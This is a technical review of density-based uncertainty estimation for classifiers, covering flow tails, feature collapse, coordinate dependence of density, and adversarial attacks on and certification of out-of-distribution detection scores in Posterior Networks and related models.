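The direct proof by Charpentier and colleagues covers Gaussian mixtures and radial flows, but their experiments also included masked autoregressive flows with 4, 8 or 16 layers. One layer of such a flow computes

u_i = (z_i − μ_i) / σ_i,

where a network calculates the shift μ_i and the scale σ_i from the coordinates before z_i. The density of z is the base density at u divided by the product of all the scales. A small scale therefore produces a tall, narrow density.

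*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) proves that these flows keep the light tails of a Gaussian base if the scales are bounded above and the shifts change at a limited rate. A tail is light if the probability beyond a given distance falls at least exponentially as that distance grows. This limits the total probability far out but not the height of the density, which could still have tall, thin spikes there.

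For flows whose networks use ReLU, the same conditions also rule out such spikes. The conditions make u grow at least in proportion to z, so the logarithm of the base density falls with the square of the distance, but dividing by the scales can raise the logarithm of the density only in proportion to the length of u. The density therefore tends to zero in every direction, and the same comparison shows that its slope stays bounded.

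Without an upper limit on the scales, the slope condition can fail. One example has three coordinates with shifts of zero and scales σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = exp(max(0, z₁)) and σ₃ = exp(−max(0, z₂)). The density is 0.06 at the origin, about 11,000 at (3, e³, 0) and about 10¹⁷ at (4, e⁴, 0). It rises without limit along the curve (t, eᵗ, 0) as t grows, even though it integrates to 1.

An encoder built from ReLU layers eventually sends its codes along a straight line, not along such a curve. The density in this example tends to zero along every straight line. Several layers together can produce a density that rises along certain straight lines, but these lines are exceptional if the rows of V are independent. This follows from a 1996 theorem by Alex Wilkie, which implies that a function built from finitely many sums, products, maxima and exponentials must eventually rise, fall or stay constant along any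 line. Since the density has a finite integral along almost every ray, it must tend to zero there.

The only case still in doubt is an unlimited scale combined with dependent rows. This could matter for the bike rental data, where masked autoregressive flows improved the Natural Posterior Network's count predictions and the larger latent spaces had more dimensions than the input.

Implementations often limit the scale. Jaini and colleagues report that unrestricted exponential scales make training unstable when the data have heavy tails, so implementations use sigmoid or tanh functions instead. They drew 10,000 samples from a heavy-tailed distribution and trained a related flow with tanh scales on half of them. The flow's tail coefficient, which is larger for heavier tails, was 0.15, the same as for the Gaussian base, compared with 0.81 for the data.

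To fit such data, they replace the Gaussian base with a Student's t distribution, whose density falls much more slowly. The slower fall would suit an uncertainty head less well. In one dimension, with a budget of 10,000, the evidence at a distance of 10 would be about 10 for a Student's t with two degrees of freedom and less than 10⁻¹⁸ for a Gaussian.

Later papers often state the result on tails for Lipschitz maps, which stretch every distance by at most a fixed factor. Examples are *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025) and *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026). Liang, Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2022), in *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows*, list bounded scales and well-behaved shifts as sufficient conditions for several flows to be Lipschitz.

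In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) prove that no fixed factor limits how much affine coupling blocks, which are closely related to masked autoregressive layers, can magnify a small change in their input. If the scale of one coordinate depends on a second, a small change in the second moves the first by an amount proportional to the first's size. The result of Jaini and colleagues still holds because it requires only an upper limit on the scales.

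Behrmann and colleagues also found that rounding errors can matter far from the data. They sent images through a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and then back through its inverse. The reconstruction error was infinite for all noise images and for 37% of texture images, but for none of the CIFAR-10 images. They conclude that the model's densities for such inputs are not meaningful. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, though rounding is less of a concern for posterior networks because they never compute the inverse.

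### Untrained networks

An untrained network can also satisfy the theorem's conditions. If a leaky ReLU encoder has random Gaussian weights, at least H inputs and at least H units in every layer, then with probability 1 the rows of V are linearly independent in every region. A standard Gaussian density satisfies the remaining condition. The evidence then tends to zero along almost every ray without any training.

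The theorem also holds when the model is badly trained. Suppose the encoder is again z = x₁ and the training inputs have x₁ near 0, but the density is a Gaussian centred at 50 with a standard deviation of 1. With a budget of 10,000, the training data get practically no evidence and an input with x₁ = 50 gets 3,989, but the evidence still vanishes as x₁ goes to infinity.

Even an encoder that has learned nothing can do well in an OODom test. Suppose the feature x₁ follows a standard Gaussian in familiar inputs, and unfamiliar inputs are familiar ones multiplied by 255. If the encoder keeps only this feature, so that z = x₁, and the density is a standard Gaussian, the evidence separates the two groups with an AUROC of 99.75%. Testing an untrained copy of a network alongside the trained one would show how much of an OODom score comes from learning.

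## Can an unfamiliar input receive a high density?

An unfamiliar input can receive a high density if the encoder gives it the same latent code as a familiar input, and a density-based head then assigns both the same evidence. It can also receive a high density if its code is distinct but lies in a region where the density is high, even though training codes almost never fall there. The far-from-data theorem doesn't rule out either case, because it covers only inputs scaled up without limit.

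### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps clearly different inputs to the same or nearly the same latent code. A classifier needs only the information that separates its classes, and training does little to make it keep the rest. In a simple case, the colour-blind shape classifier of Charpentier and colleagues assigns a cup in a new colour exactly as much evidence as a familiar cup.

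van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate collapse in two dimensions. They trained a network to separate two round clusters of points and then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The encoder squeezed the plane onto a single line. One grid point that lay well away from both clusters ended up among the codes of a class, where no measure of density or distance could flag it.

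In these models, the training loss even rewards collapse. Deep kernel learning places a Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between inputs, on top of an encoder. Its loss includes the log determinant of a matrix of similarities between training codes. For two codes with similarity k and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − k². It falls from 1.21 for unrelated codes to 0.21 for identical ones, so the encoder can lower the loss by moving codes together. The Posterior Network's loss is also lower when the codes of each class fill a small volume with high density. Neither loss penalizes the encoder for moving unfamiliar inputs into the same region.

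### Why some collapse is unavoidable

The Borsuk–Ulam theorem states that any continuous function assigning H numbers to each point of a sphere in H + 1 dimensions gives the same H numbers to at least one pair of opposite points. For H = 1, the sphere is a circle and the proof is short. Moving halfway around the circle reverses the sign of the difference between a point's value and the opposite point's value. This difference varies continuously, so it must be zero somewhere along the way.

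If the latent dimension H is smaller than the input dimension D, the input space contains spheres of every size in H + 1 dimensions. Because the encoder is continuous, any such sphere of diameter d has two opposite points with the same code. So for any distance d, there are two inputs exactly that far apart with the same evidence, however the model is trained.

The argument also works for valid images. A CIFAR-10 image can be written as a row of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Consider the images whose rows consist of at most 17 blocks, each all 0s or all 1s, except that the numbers at the 16 or fewer boundaries may lie in between. One can map a sphere in 17 dimensions continuously to such images so that opposite points become negatives of each other. Any continuous encoder with 16 latent dimensions therefore gives at least one of these images the same code as its negative, although the two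 are about 55 apart, almost the largest distance possible.

The theorem doesn't imply that either input resembles the training data, so both striped images may correctly get little evidence. A familiar input can even have a code that no other input shares. For example, the encoder z = x₁² + x₂² reduces two numbers to one, but only the origin has the code 0. Whether unfamiliar inputs share codes with familiar ones therefore depends on the trained encoder.

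In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It classified new images of these classes with 95% accuracy, but when it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The researchers tried to detect the dogs with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class mean relative to the spread of the data. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

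### Density depends on the coordinates

Even if every input had its own code and the density model were exactly right, whether an input had a low density would depend on the choice of coordinates (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020, *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*). An invertible change of coordinates preserves all information about an input, but it divides the density at each point by the factor by which it expands volume there. It can therefore change which of two inputs has the higher density.

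For example, let x lie between 0 and 1, with 90% of the data spread evenly over the lower half and 10% over the upper half. A new coordinate z stretches the lower half to fill the range from 0 to 0.95 and squeezes the upper half into the range from 0.95 to 1.

| | Lower half of x | Upper half of x |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 90% | 10% |
| Density of x | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Density of z | 0.95 | 2 |
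| Density divided by a background density, in either coordinate | 1.8 | 0.2 |

A detector that flags low densities would flag the upper half in the first coordinate and the lower half in the second, even though changing coordinates makes no observation rarer.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that such changes of variable can produce almost any ranking of points by density. In one dimension, given a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, one can define z so that its rate of change with x is p(x)/s(x). The density of z is then p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). If the score is constant, every point gets the same density, so a detector cannot use density to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A second theorem covers changes that leave the overall distribution the same, such as those that map a standard Gaussian in two or more dimensions to itself. Even these changes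 can swap the densities of any two chosen points.

In a posterior network, the encoder determines the latent coordinates in which density is measured. Doubling all codes leaves the ranking of inputs by density unchanged, but stretching some parts of the latent space more than others can reverse it. The linear decoder of a Natural Posterior Network limits this stretching, but the encoder can still stretch codes unevenly along latent directions that don't affect the class probabilities.

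Charpentier and colleagues cite this work and reply that their latent space is low-dimensional, task-specific and made of meaningful features. However, Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem can persist even in such a space. Their theorems show that coordinates could cause the problem, but not that training produces such coordinates. The reply is therefore a claim about trained encoders, and only experiments can support it.

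The ratio in the last row of the table avoids the problem. It is the density of the data divided by a background density, here one that is uniform in x. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same. But someone has to choose the background, which amounts to stating in advance what unfamiliar inputs look like. A posterior network makes this choice implicitly, because its vacuity depends on how the density compares with a constant. This is equivalent to using a background that is uniform in the coordinates the encoder has learned.

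### High density where data are rare

In a high-dimensional space, the point of highest density can lie in a region where samples almost never fall. In a standard Gaussian with 16 dimensions, for example, a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 16 squares that each average 1, so a typical sample lies about √16 = 4 from the centre. The density at the centre is e^(16/2) = e⁸, or about 3,000, times the density at that distance. Yet only about one sample in 16 million falls within a distance of 1 from the centre, because a ball of that radius has so little volume.

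If a Natural Posterior Network had this density and a certainty budget of (4π)⁸, an input at the centre would get evidence of 256, while a typical training input would get 0.09. With ten classes, the vacuity would be 0.04 at the centre and 0.99 for the typical input. An unfamiliar image would be at the centre if each of its features had the average value. The effect is much smaller in the six dimensions of the original Posterior Network, where the density at the centre is e³, or about 20, times the density at a typical training input.

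Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore propose a different test. An input is typical if −log p(x) is close to its average over the distribution, which is the entropy. For a standard Gaussian in H dimensions, this condition becomes

½ · |H − ‖z‖²| ≤ ε,

which describes a shell around the radius √H. The test rejects inputs near the centre as well as inputs far outside the shell. In practice, the authors compare the average of −log p(x) over a batch of inputs with its average over the training data, and they set the threshold by resampling held-out data.

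The typicality test can't detect unfamiliar inputs whose densities are similar to those of familiar ones. Its result also depends on the coordinates, because every input passes in coordinates where the density is constant. Li and colleagues add that the result depends on which property of the sample one examines. For example, the centre of a Gaussian is at an unusual distance from the mean, but the average of its coordinates is 0, as one would expect of a typical sample.

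Posterior networks don't use a typicality test, since their evidence always rises with density. The density-aware model of Yoon and Kim caps its rescaled density at the highest value among the training examples. This limits the evidence at an empty centre, but the evidence there can still be high.

### Normalizing flows on raw pixels

These problems became prominent when researchers fitted flows directly to images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the flow Glow on CIFAR-10 and evaluated it on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images 2.389, where a lower number means a higher density. Over 3,072 dimensions, this difference totals about 3,300 bits, so the average SVHN image had a density roughly 2^3,300 times that of the average new CIFAR-10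 image.

A flow trained on clothing images also gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing, and two other kinds of generative model did the same. The effect was not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images. In Glow, the high densities came mainly from the Jacobian determinant, but a flow modified to keep this term constant had the same problem.

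Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute the effect to what the flow learns. Each layer of the flows they studied predicts some pixels from the others, and the density is high when the predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any photograph, so a layer trained on one set of images also predicts the pixels of another. Images of house numbers are especially easy to predict because they contain large patches of a single colour. When Kirichenko et al. narrowed the networks inside the layers so that these networks could not simply copy nearby pixels, a flow trained on images of clothing gave images of digits lower densities than images of clothing.

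The same paper proves that training on familiar data alone cannot guarantee low density at OOD points. The proof starts with any bounded density, a set of training points and a finite set of OOD points. It leaves the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training points, which together hold at most half of the total probability, and moves all the remaining probability into tiny balls around the OOD points. The new density has the same value at every training point and can be arbitrarily high at the OOD points. For a fixed encoder, the Posterior Network's loss and certainty budget would be the same for both densities. Such spikes are unlikely in a smooth flow, so the model's protection comes from the shape of the densities that flows tend to learn, in addition to the budget.

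The usual reply is that features learned for a task avoid the failures of raw pixels, and results from Kirichenko and colleagues partly support this. They fitted flows to 1,792 features from a network trained on ImageNet. With house numbers or celebrity faces as the familiar data, the AUROC was close to 100%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD data, it was 73%. The familiar images now mostly received higher densities than the OOD images, but the two groups still overlapped substantially.

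A posterior network can still assign more evidence to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. The 2023 study by Charpentier and colleagues trained a Natural Posterior Network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on celebrity faces. With standard joint training, the evidence score had an AUROC of 28.9%, meaning that in most pairs of a face and a CIFAR-100 image, the face got more evidence. Faces are not entirely new to the network, because CIFAR-100 includes classes for men, women and children. This could explain why faces get some evidence, but it hardly explains why they get more than CIFAR-100 images.

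### Making the encoder keep more information

One way to reduce collapse is to require the encoder to respond to every change in the input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe three ways to do this, and the 2023 study also tests a reconstruction term.

| Remedy | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | the loss rises when the encoder's sensitivity to its input departs from a fixed value | only a soft limit, and hard to tune |
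| Residual connections with spectral normalization | each block adds a limited change to its input instead of replacing it | gives no guarantee where the network reduces the number of dimensions |
| Reversible layers | every layer is invertible | needs as many latent dimensions as input dimensions, and a lot of memory |
| Reconstruction term | a second network must rebuild the input from the encoder's features | the code used for the density may still lose information |

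By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, none of these remedies can remove collapse completely when the latent code has fewer dimensions than the input.

van Amersfoort and colleagues chose residual connections with spectral normalization. They also limited the batch normalization layers, which in trained networks could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD data, one deep kernel model reached an AUROC of 95.9% with a constrained encoder and 49.8% with an unconstrained one. For a second model, the values were 95.8% and 87.6%. However, the constrained encoder was a wide residual network and the unconstrained one was VGG-19, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

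In a cleaner comparison, the 2023 study by Charpentier and colleagues tested encoders without residual connections, with them, and with both residual connections and spectral normalization. Each encoder was tested with two heads, that of a Natural Posterior Network and the Gaussian process of van Amersfoort and colleagues. In a two-dimensional example, the two classes differed only in their horizontal position, so an encoder could discard the vertical position without losing accuracy. Residual connections alone prevented most of the collapse. The reconstruction term did not stop the encoder from reducing the plane to one dimension.

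On images, the full constraint improved OOD detection for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but made no significant difference for CIFAR-100 or for Camelyon, a set of tissue images. The constraint also reduced accuracy on altered versions of the familiar data. For example, encoders trained on grey digits did worse on coloured digits when the constraint made them keep colour. The paper suggests that features irrelevant to the task may introduce misleading correlations. The reconstruction term brought small gains on digits and none on the more complex images, possibly because it rebuilt the image from features before the pooling layer and so didn't require the final code to keep the same information.

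Preventing collapse therefore helps if the classifier should flag a change such as a new colour, and does harm if it should classify the input as usual despite the change.

### Training the encoder and the head

The same study found larger effects from the training procedure. Giving the encoder and the head separate learning rates, called decoupling, improved both the Brier score and OOD detection for the Natural Posterior Network with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. For the same model and data, the table shows the AUROC of the evidence score under joint training and when the head is fitted to a frozen encoder.

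| Training procedure | Average over five OOD sets | Average without scaled images | House numbers | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 63.9% | 54.9% | 65.0% | 28.9% |
| Joint, with batch normalization | 66.2% | 57.7% | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| Joint, with the encoder's last layer reset | 69.0% | 61.3% | 74.7% | 32.5% |
| Frozen encoder | 53.5% | 41.9% | 44.0% | 24.4% |
| Frozen encoder, with batch normalization | 52.3% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 23.7% |
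| Frozen encoder, with its last layer reset | 61.9% | 52.4% | 59.5% | 26.8% |

One of the five OOD sets contains images of house numbers with their pixel values multiplied by 255, and every version scored 100% on it. Without this set, the average scores of two of the three versions with a frozen encoder fall below 50%, which means they assigned more evidence to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones more often than not. The perfect scores on the scaled images fit the far-from-data theorem, but including them in the average hides failures on images within the normal range.

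A likely reason joint training does better is that the encoder can arrange its codes in a shape that the flow can fit. The paper points to the difficulty of fitting densities in high-dimensional latent spaces. Changing the prior or the weight of the entropy bonus had little effect in comparison.

### Is feature distance the right question?

Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. The dogs with the features of cats do come from a different distribution, but their features are not far from those of the training data. Even a better density model could not separate the dogs from the cats where their features coincide.

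The paper tests how often features coincide using four networks trained on ImageNet and three OOD sets. For each pair of network and OOD set, it trains an "oracle", a linear classifier that sees examples of both familiar and OOD features. A real detector has no access to the OOD examples. Even the oracle made many errors on difficult sets, and the paper calls these errors irreducible for any method based on these features. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

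A second source of error is that useful differences can be lost among irrelevant ones. Principal components are the directions in which the data vary most. Reducing the features to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components that worked best for a given OOD set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But components chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so one can't tell which components to keep without knowing the OOD data.

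These errors fell slowly as networks got larger. The largest, a vision transformer pre-trained on images from the internet, still had an oracle error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the standard ImageNet list.

In the experiment most relevant to density-based heads, Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to the ImageNet features of a residual network. They then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. As they did this, the mixture described familiar data increasingly poorly, but OOD detection steadily improved.

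A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The true density of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual. A Gaussian model with its mean far below 0 fits the familiar data badly, but it ranks larger values as more unusual and reaches 92.1%. If the OOD inputs had mean −2 instead, the same model would reach only 7.9%. The best score therefore depends on the OOD distribution, as it does for density ratios.

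Li and colleagues also object that uncertainty about a network's weights vanishes as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. This objection applies less well to posterior networks, because evidence in a density-based head can stay near zero where the density is near zero, however large the training set. Li and colleagues did not test posterior networks, but these also score inputs through their features, so the problems of coinciding and irrelevant features remain.

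### Unfamiliar with respect to a task

The task-dependent definition of OOD that Charpentier and colleagues defend suits changes that don't affect the correct label. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner may want its classifier to keep working on slightly different images, and a detector that flagged all of them would be useless. Li and colleagues agree that many applications need models to cope with such changes rather than detect them.

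The defence is weaker for inputs from new classes. A classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks has no correct label for a dog, so the difference between dogs and cats matters to anyone who relies on its output. Training ignores that difference only because the training set contained no dogs, and features that separate the known classes from each other don't necessarily separate them from other inputs.

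Training an encoder on a broader task can make more differences between inputs relevant. In the 2023 study, Charpentier and colleagues pre-trained encoders on either CIFAR-100 or ImageNet before joint training on CIFAR-100. The evidence score's average AUROC was 76.9% with CIFAR-100 pre-training and 89.1% with ImageNet. With house numbers as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data, it rose from 65.7% to 92.0%, but with faces it rose only from 58.1% to 64.8%. A test can also be easier than it appears if the pre-training data include the OOD classes. Li and colleagues saw a jump in detection in that case.

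## Can small deliberate changes to an input defeat the uncertainty score?

Yes, changes too small for a person to notice can make an evidential model or a Posterior Network assign high evidence to an unfamiliar photograph. The far-from-data theorem doesn't rule this out, because it gives the limit of the evidence as an input moves outward along a ray, while an attacker looks for the worst input close to a given one.

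Suppose the latent code is a single number z = w · x, where the vector w has length 10. The density is a standard Gaussian and the certainty budget is 10,000, so the theorem applies. With ten classes, an unfamiliar image with code 5 gets evidence of 0.015 and a vacuity of 0.999. A change of length 0.3 in the direction opposite to w lowers the code to 2, which raises the evidence to 540 and reduces the vacuity to 0.02. In a CIFAR-10 image, a change of this length averages about 0.005 per pixel value. A random change of the same length typically moves the code by 0.05 and leaves the evidence near 0.02, so a test with random noise would miss the problem.

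### Attacks on four Dirichlet models

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, ran the first large study of such attacks. They tested four methods: the Posterior Network, evidential deep learning, a newer version of the Prior Network, and a distilled network that learns a Dirichlet distribution from an ensemble's predictions. They trained the models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sets of measurements, Segment and Sensorless Drive. Charpentier (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data*, counts more than 138,800 attack settings in the study.

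Label attacks are designed to make the predicted class wrong, while uncertainty attacks are designed to change the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution so that familiar inputs look unfamiliar, or the reverse. The attack radius limits the total length of the change to the input. For CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 allows an average change of about 0.009 per color value, or roughly two of the 255 brightness steps.

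Charpentier prefers that a model classify an attacked image as it would the original, rather than flag it, because a person usually sees no difference between the two. A model that gets the class wrong should at least report high uncertainty, and the study also tested whether models do this.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under label attacks, and the AUC-PR for using differential entropy to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. The published scores are possible only if correct predictions are the positive class, so the chance-level AUC-PR equals the accuracy.

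| Model | No attack: accuracy | No attack: AUC-PR | Radius 0.2: accuracy | Radius 0.2: AUC-PR | Radius 0.5: accuracy | Radius 0.5: AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 89.5% | 98.7% | 51.7% | 56.2% | 13.2% | 7.8% |
| Prior Network | 88.2% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 37.6% |
| Distilled network | 86.1% | 97.6% | 59.1% | 78.3% | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| Evidential deep learning | 89.8% | 97.9% | 48.8% | 57.2% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

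Much of the fall in AUC-PR reflects the fall in accuracy. But at a radius of 0.5 all four models score below chance, even though these attacks did not target the uncertainty. The Prior Network kept the highest accuracy, possibly because its training included out-of-distribution images.

The models were also poor at detecting attacked images. Half the images in the test were attacked, so guessing gives an AUC-PR of 50% and a completely reversed ranking gives 30.7%. The Posterior Network reached 66.9% at a radius of 0.2 but only 32.9% at a radius of 1, so it assigned nearly all the attacked images lower uncertainty than the originals. These scores use differential entropy as the uncertainty measure. With mutual information instead, Kopetzki and colleagues reported 65.9% at a radius of 1 in the first version of the paper, from 2020.

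Uncertainty attacks damaged OOD detection even more. The next table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD data.

| Model | No attack | OOD images attacked, radius 0.1 | OOD images attacked, radius 0.5 | Familiar images attacked, radius 0.1 | Familiar images attacked, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 87.0% | 71.0% | 33.5% | 71.9% | 30.2% |
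| Prior Network | 62.4% | 48.0% | 14.8% | 48.2% | 13.8% |
| Distilled network | 87.0% | 78.1% | 26.2% | 76.0% | 29.3% |
| Evidential deep learning | 88.0% | 72.0% | 47.9% | 69.1% | 24.6% |

Estimating density gave the Posterior Network no clear advantage against these attacks. On MNIST, with Japanese characters as the OOD data, its AUROC fell from 91.6% to 62.6% when the attacks changed the OOD images by up to 1. Two of the other models scored higher under the same attacks, the Prior Network at 97.7% and the distilled network at 95.8%.

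On Sensorless Drive, attacks on the OOD inputs lowered the Posterior Network's AUROC from 85.3% to 27.3% at a radius of 0.5, but the AUROC rose to 86.7% at a radius of 2 and 99.5% at 4. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that the network's density model explains the good scores for large changes. However, an attacker who may make a change of length 4 may also make one of length 0.5, so the best possible attack cannot weaken as the radius grows. The rise therefore shows that the search for attacks failed at large radii, possibly because large steps moved the codes to places where the density is almost zero and its gradient gives no useful direction.

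### What smoothing certifies

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a better attack might succeed. A certificate gives a bound on the score that holds for every change within a given radius. Kopetzki and colleagues obtained one with median smoothing, a form of randomized smoothing. They add Gaussian noise to an input many times, compute the uncertainty score of each noisy copy, and use the median as the new score.

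The median is stable because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs largely overlap. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has length r, the new median lies between two percentiles of the scores around the original input. For r = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The bounds hold only with high probability because they rely on percentiles estimated from a finite sample.

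To certify OOD detection, the researchers assume that each familiar input gets the highest uncertainty its bounds allow and each OOD input the lowest. The resulting AUC-PR is the guaranteed minimum. For the Posterior Network on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.1, this minimum was 35.0%, and the AUC-PR under actual attack was 56.6%. Half the inputs were OOD, so guessing gives 50% and a completely reversed ranking gives 30.7%, the lowest possible score. At a radius of 0.5, the guaranteed minimum was also 30.7%, so it guaranteed nothing about detection.

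Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that smoothing significantly increases robustness, but the comparison overstates the benefit because the tests with and without smoothing have different chance levels. Without smoothing, a completely reversed ranking scores 15.4%, which implies a chance level of about 28%, compared with 50% with smoothing. When attacks changed the familiar images at a radius of 0.5, smoothing raised the Posterior Network's AUC-PR from 22.4% to 50.6%, so a partly reversed ranking became a random one. At a radius of 0.1, smoothing lowered the score from 64.3%, far above chance, to 56.6%, only slightly above chance.

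Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, had little further effect. Combining smoothing with training on label attacks lowered the Posterior Network's AUC-PR from 65.6% to 46.6% at a radius of 0.2 but raised it from 50.6% to 57.7% at 0.5.

The 2020 version of the study shows a possible drawback. In it, Kopetzki and colleagues set a threshold and certified each decision to accept an image as familiar or reject it as OOD. The table shows the share of correct decisions with a certificate, for smoothing noise of 0.1.

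| Training | Posterior Network: familiar | Posterior Network: OOD | Prior Network: familiar | Prior Network: OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.6% | 99.3% | 83.2% | 3.7% |
| With random noise | 63.3% | 93.4% | 1.5% | 97.5% |
| With label attacks | 22.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| With uncertainty attacks | 30.3% | 94.9% | 1.1% | 99.2% |

Training on attacks mostly made a model more robust on one group and less robust on the other. For the Posterior Network, training on plain random noise balanced the two groups better than training on either kind of attack. A certificate guarantees only that a decision stays the same, even if it is wrong. With ordinary training, for example, the Posterior Network made certified rejections of 74.9% of familiar images.

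### Training against the worst case nearby

Hein and colleagues call their training with noise images, which searches near each image for its most confident version, adversarial confidence-enhancing training (ACET). Its loss is

average cross-entropy on the training images + λ · E[ max log p_k(u) ],

where the maximum runs over all classes k and all images u whose pixel values differ from those of a noise image z by at most 0.3. The expectation E averages over noise images, and the search approximates the maximum.

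Hein and colleagues compared ACET with ordinary training and with training on the same noise images without the search. The table shows average confidence for CIFAR-10, where 10% is the lowest possible value.

| Images | Ordinary training | Noise without search | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Most confident image found near noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 test images | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

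The middle column shows that testing only single points can be misleading. The network had the lowest possible confidence on noise but almost complete confidence on inputs very close to it. ACET removed most of this overconfidence without reducing accuracy, with a test error of 8.4% against 8.9% for ordinary training. It helped less with attacked photographs. The network's average confidence on them fell, but the AUROC for telling them from clean ones was 51.2%, about the same as guessing.

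### A bound for a whole neighbourhood

The ACET results come from a search, so they leave open whether a stronger search would find confident images. Meinke and Hein replaced the search with a proof. Their model combines an ordinary classifier with two mixtures of Gaussians fitted to the inputs themselves, one for familiar images and one for OOD images. With q_k(x) for the classifier's probability of class k, the model predicts

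p_k(x) = (q_k(x) · p_in(x) + (λ/K) · p_out(x)) / (p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)).

Here p_in and p_out are the two densities, K is the number of classes and λ is the assumed ratio of OOD to familiar inputs, which they set to 1. As in the Posterior Network, the prediction is a weighted average of the classifier's output and the uniform distribution, but this model compares p_in with p_out, whereas the Posterior Network compares its density with a constant.

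The bound covers every input x within a distance R of a given input x₀:

p_k(x) ≤ (1/K) · (1 + K·b/λ) / (1 + b/λ).

The number b is an upper limit on p_in divided by a lower limit on p_out. To find these limits, one uses the fact that moving by at most R can bring x at most R closer to any Gaussian's centre and take it at most R farther away. If the familiar mixture has centres μ_i, widths σ_i and weights a_i, and the OOD mixture has centres ν_j, widths θ_j and weights c_j, then

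b = Σ a_i · exp(−max(d(x₀, μ_i) − R, 0)² / 2σ_i²) / Σ c_j · exp(−(d(x₀, ν_j) + R)² / 2θ_j²).

For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers, there are ten classes, and both densities are centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. If x₀ = 5 and R = 1, then b is 0.06, and confidence cannot exceed 15.1% for any input between 4 and 6. The true maximum is at most 10.4%. The bound is looser because it combines the familiar density at 4 with the OOD density at 6.

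The bound holds for any classifier, however overconfident, because it assumes only that q_k is at most 1. But the method needs OOD examples to fit the second mixture, for which Meinke and Hein used 80 million small images from the internet. The bound is also useful only where the familiar density is much lower than the OOD density throughout the neighbourhood. With ten classes and λ = 1, guaranteeing at most 11% confidence requires b to be no more than about 0.011.

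Meinke and Hein's Theorem 3.1 also limits class probabilities far from the data. Beyond a distance that one can calculate from the mixtures, every class probability is at most (1 + ε)/K, where K is the number of classes. The theorem requires every OOD Gaussian to be wider than every familiar one, so that the familiar density falls faster. During training, Meinke and Hein keep each OOD width at least twice the largest familiar width.

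They then tested other methods inside the certified neighbourhoods of 200 noise images. An attack succeeded if it found an image on which the model's confidence was higher than its median confidence on familiar images. Every attack on evidential deep learning succeeded, on all five data sets, although that model had separated ordinary noise from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 89.9%. Against ACET, the success rate was 3.0% for house numbers, 3.5% for CIFAR-100 and zero for the other three data sets. No attack succeeded against the certified model, whose test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network. These neighbourhoods all surround noise images, which are much easier to tell from photographs than other photographs are.

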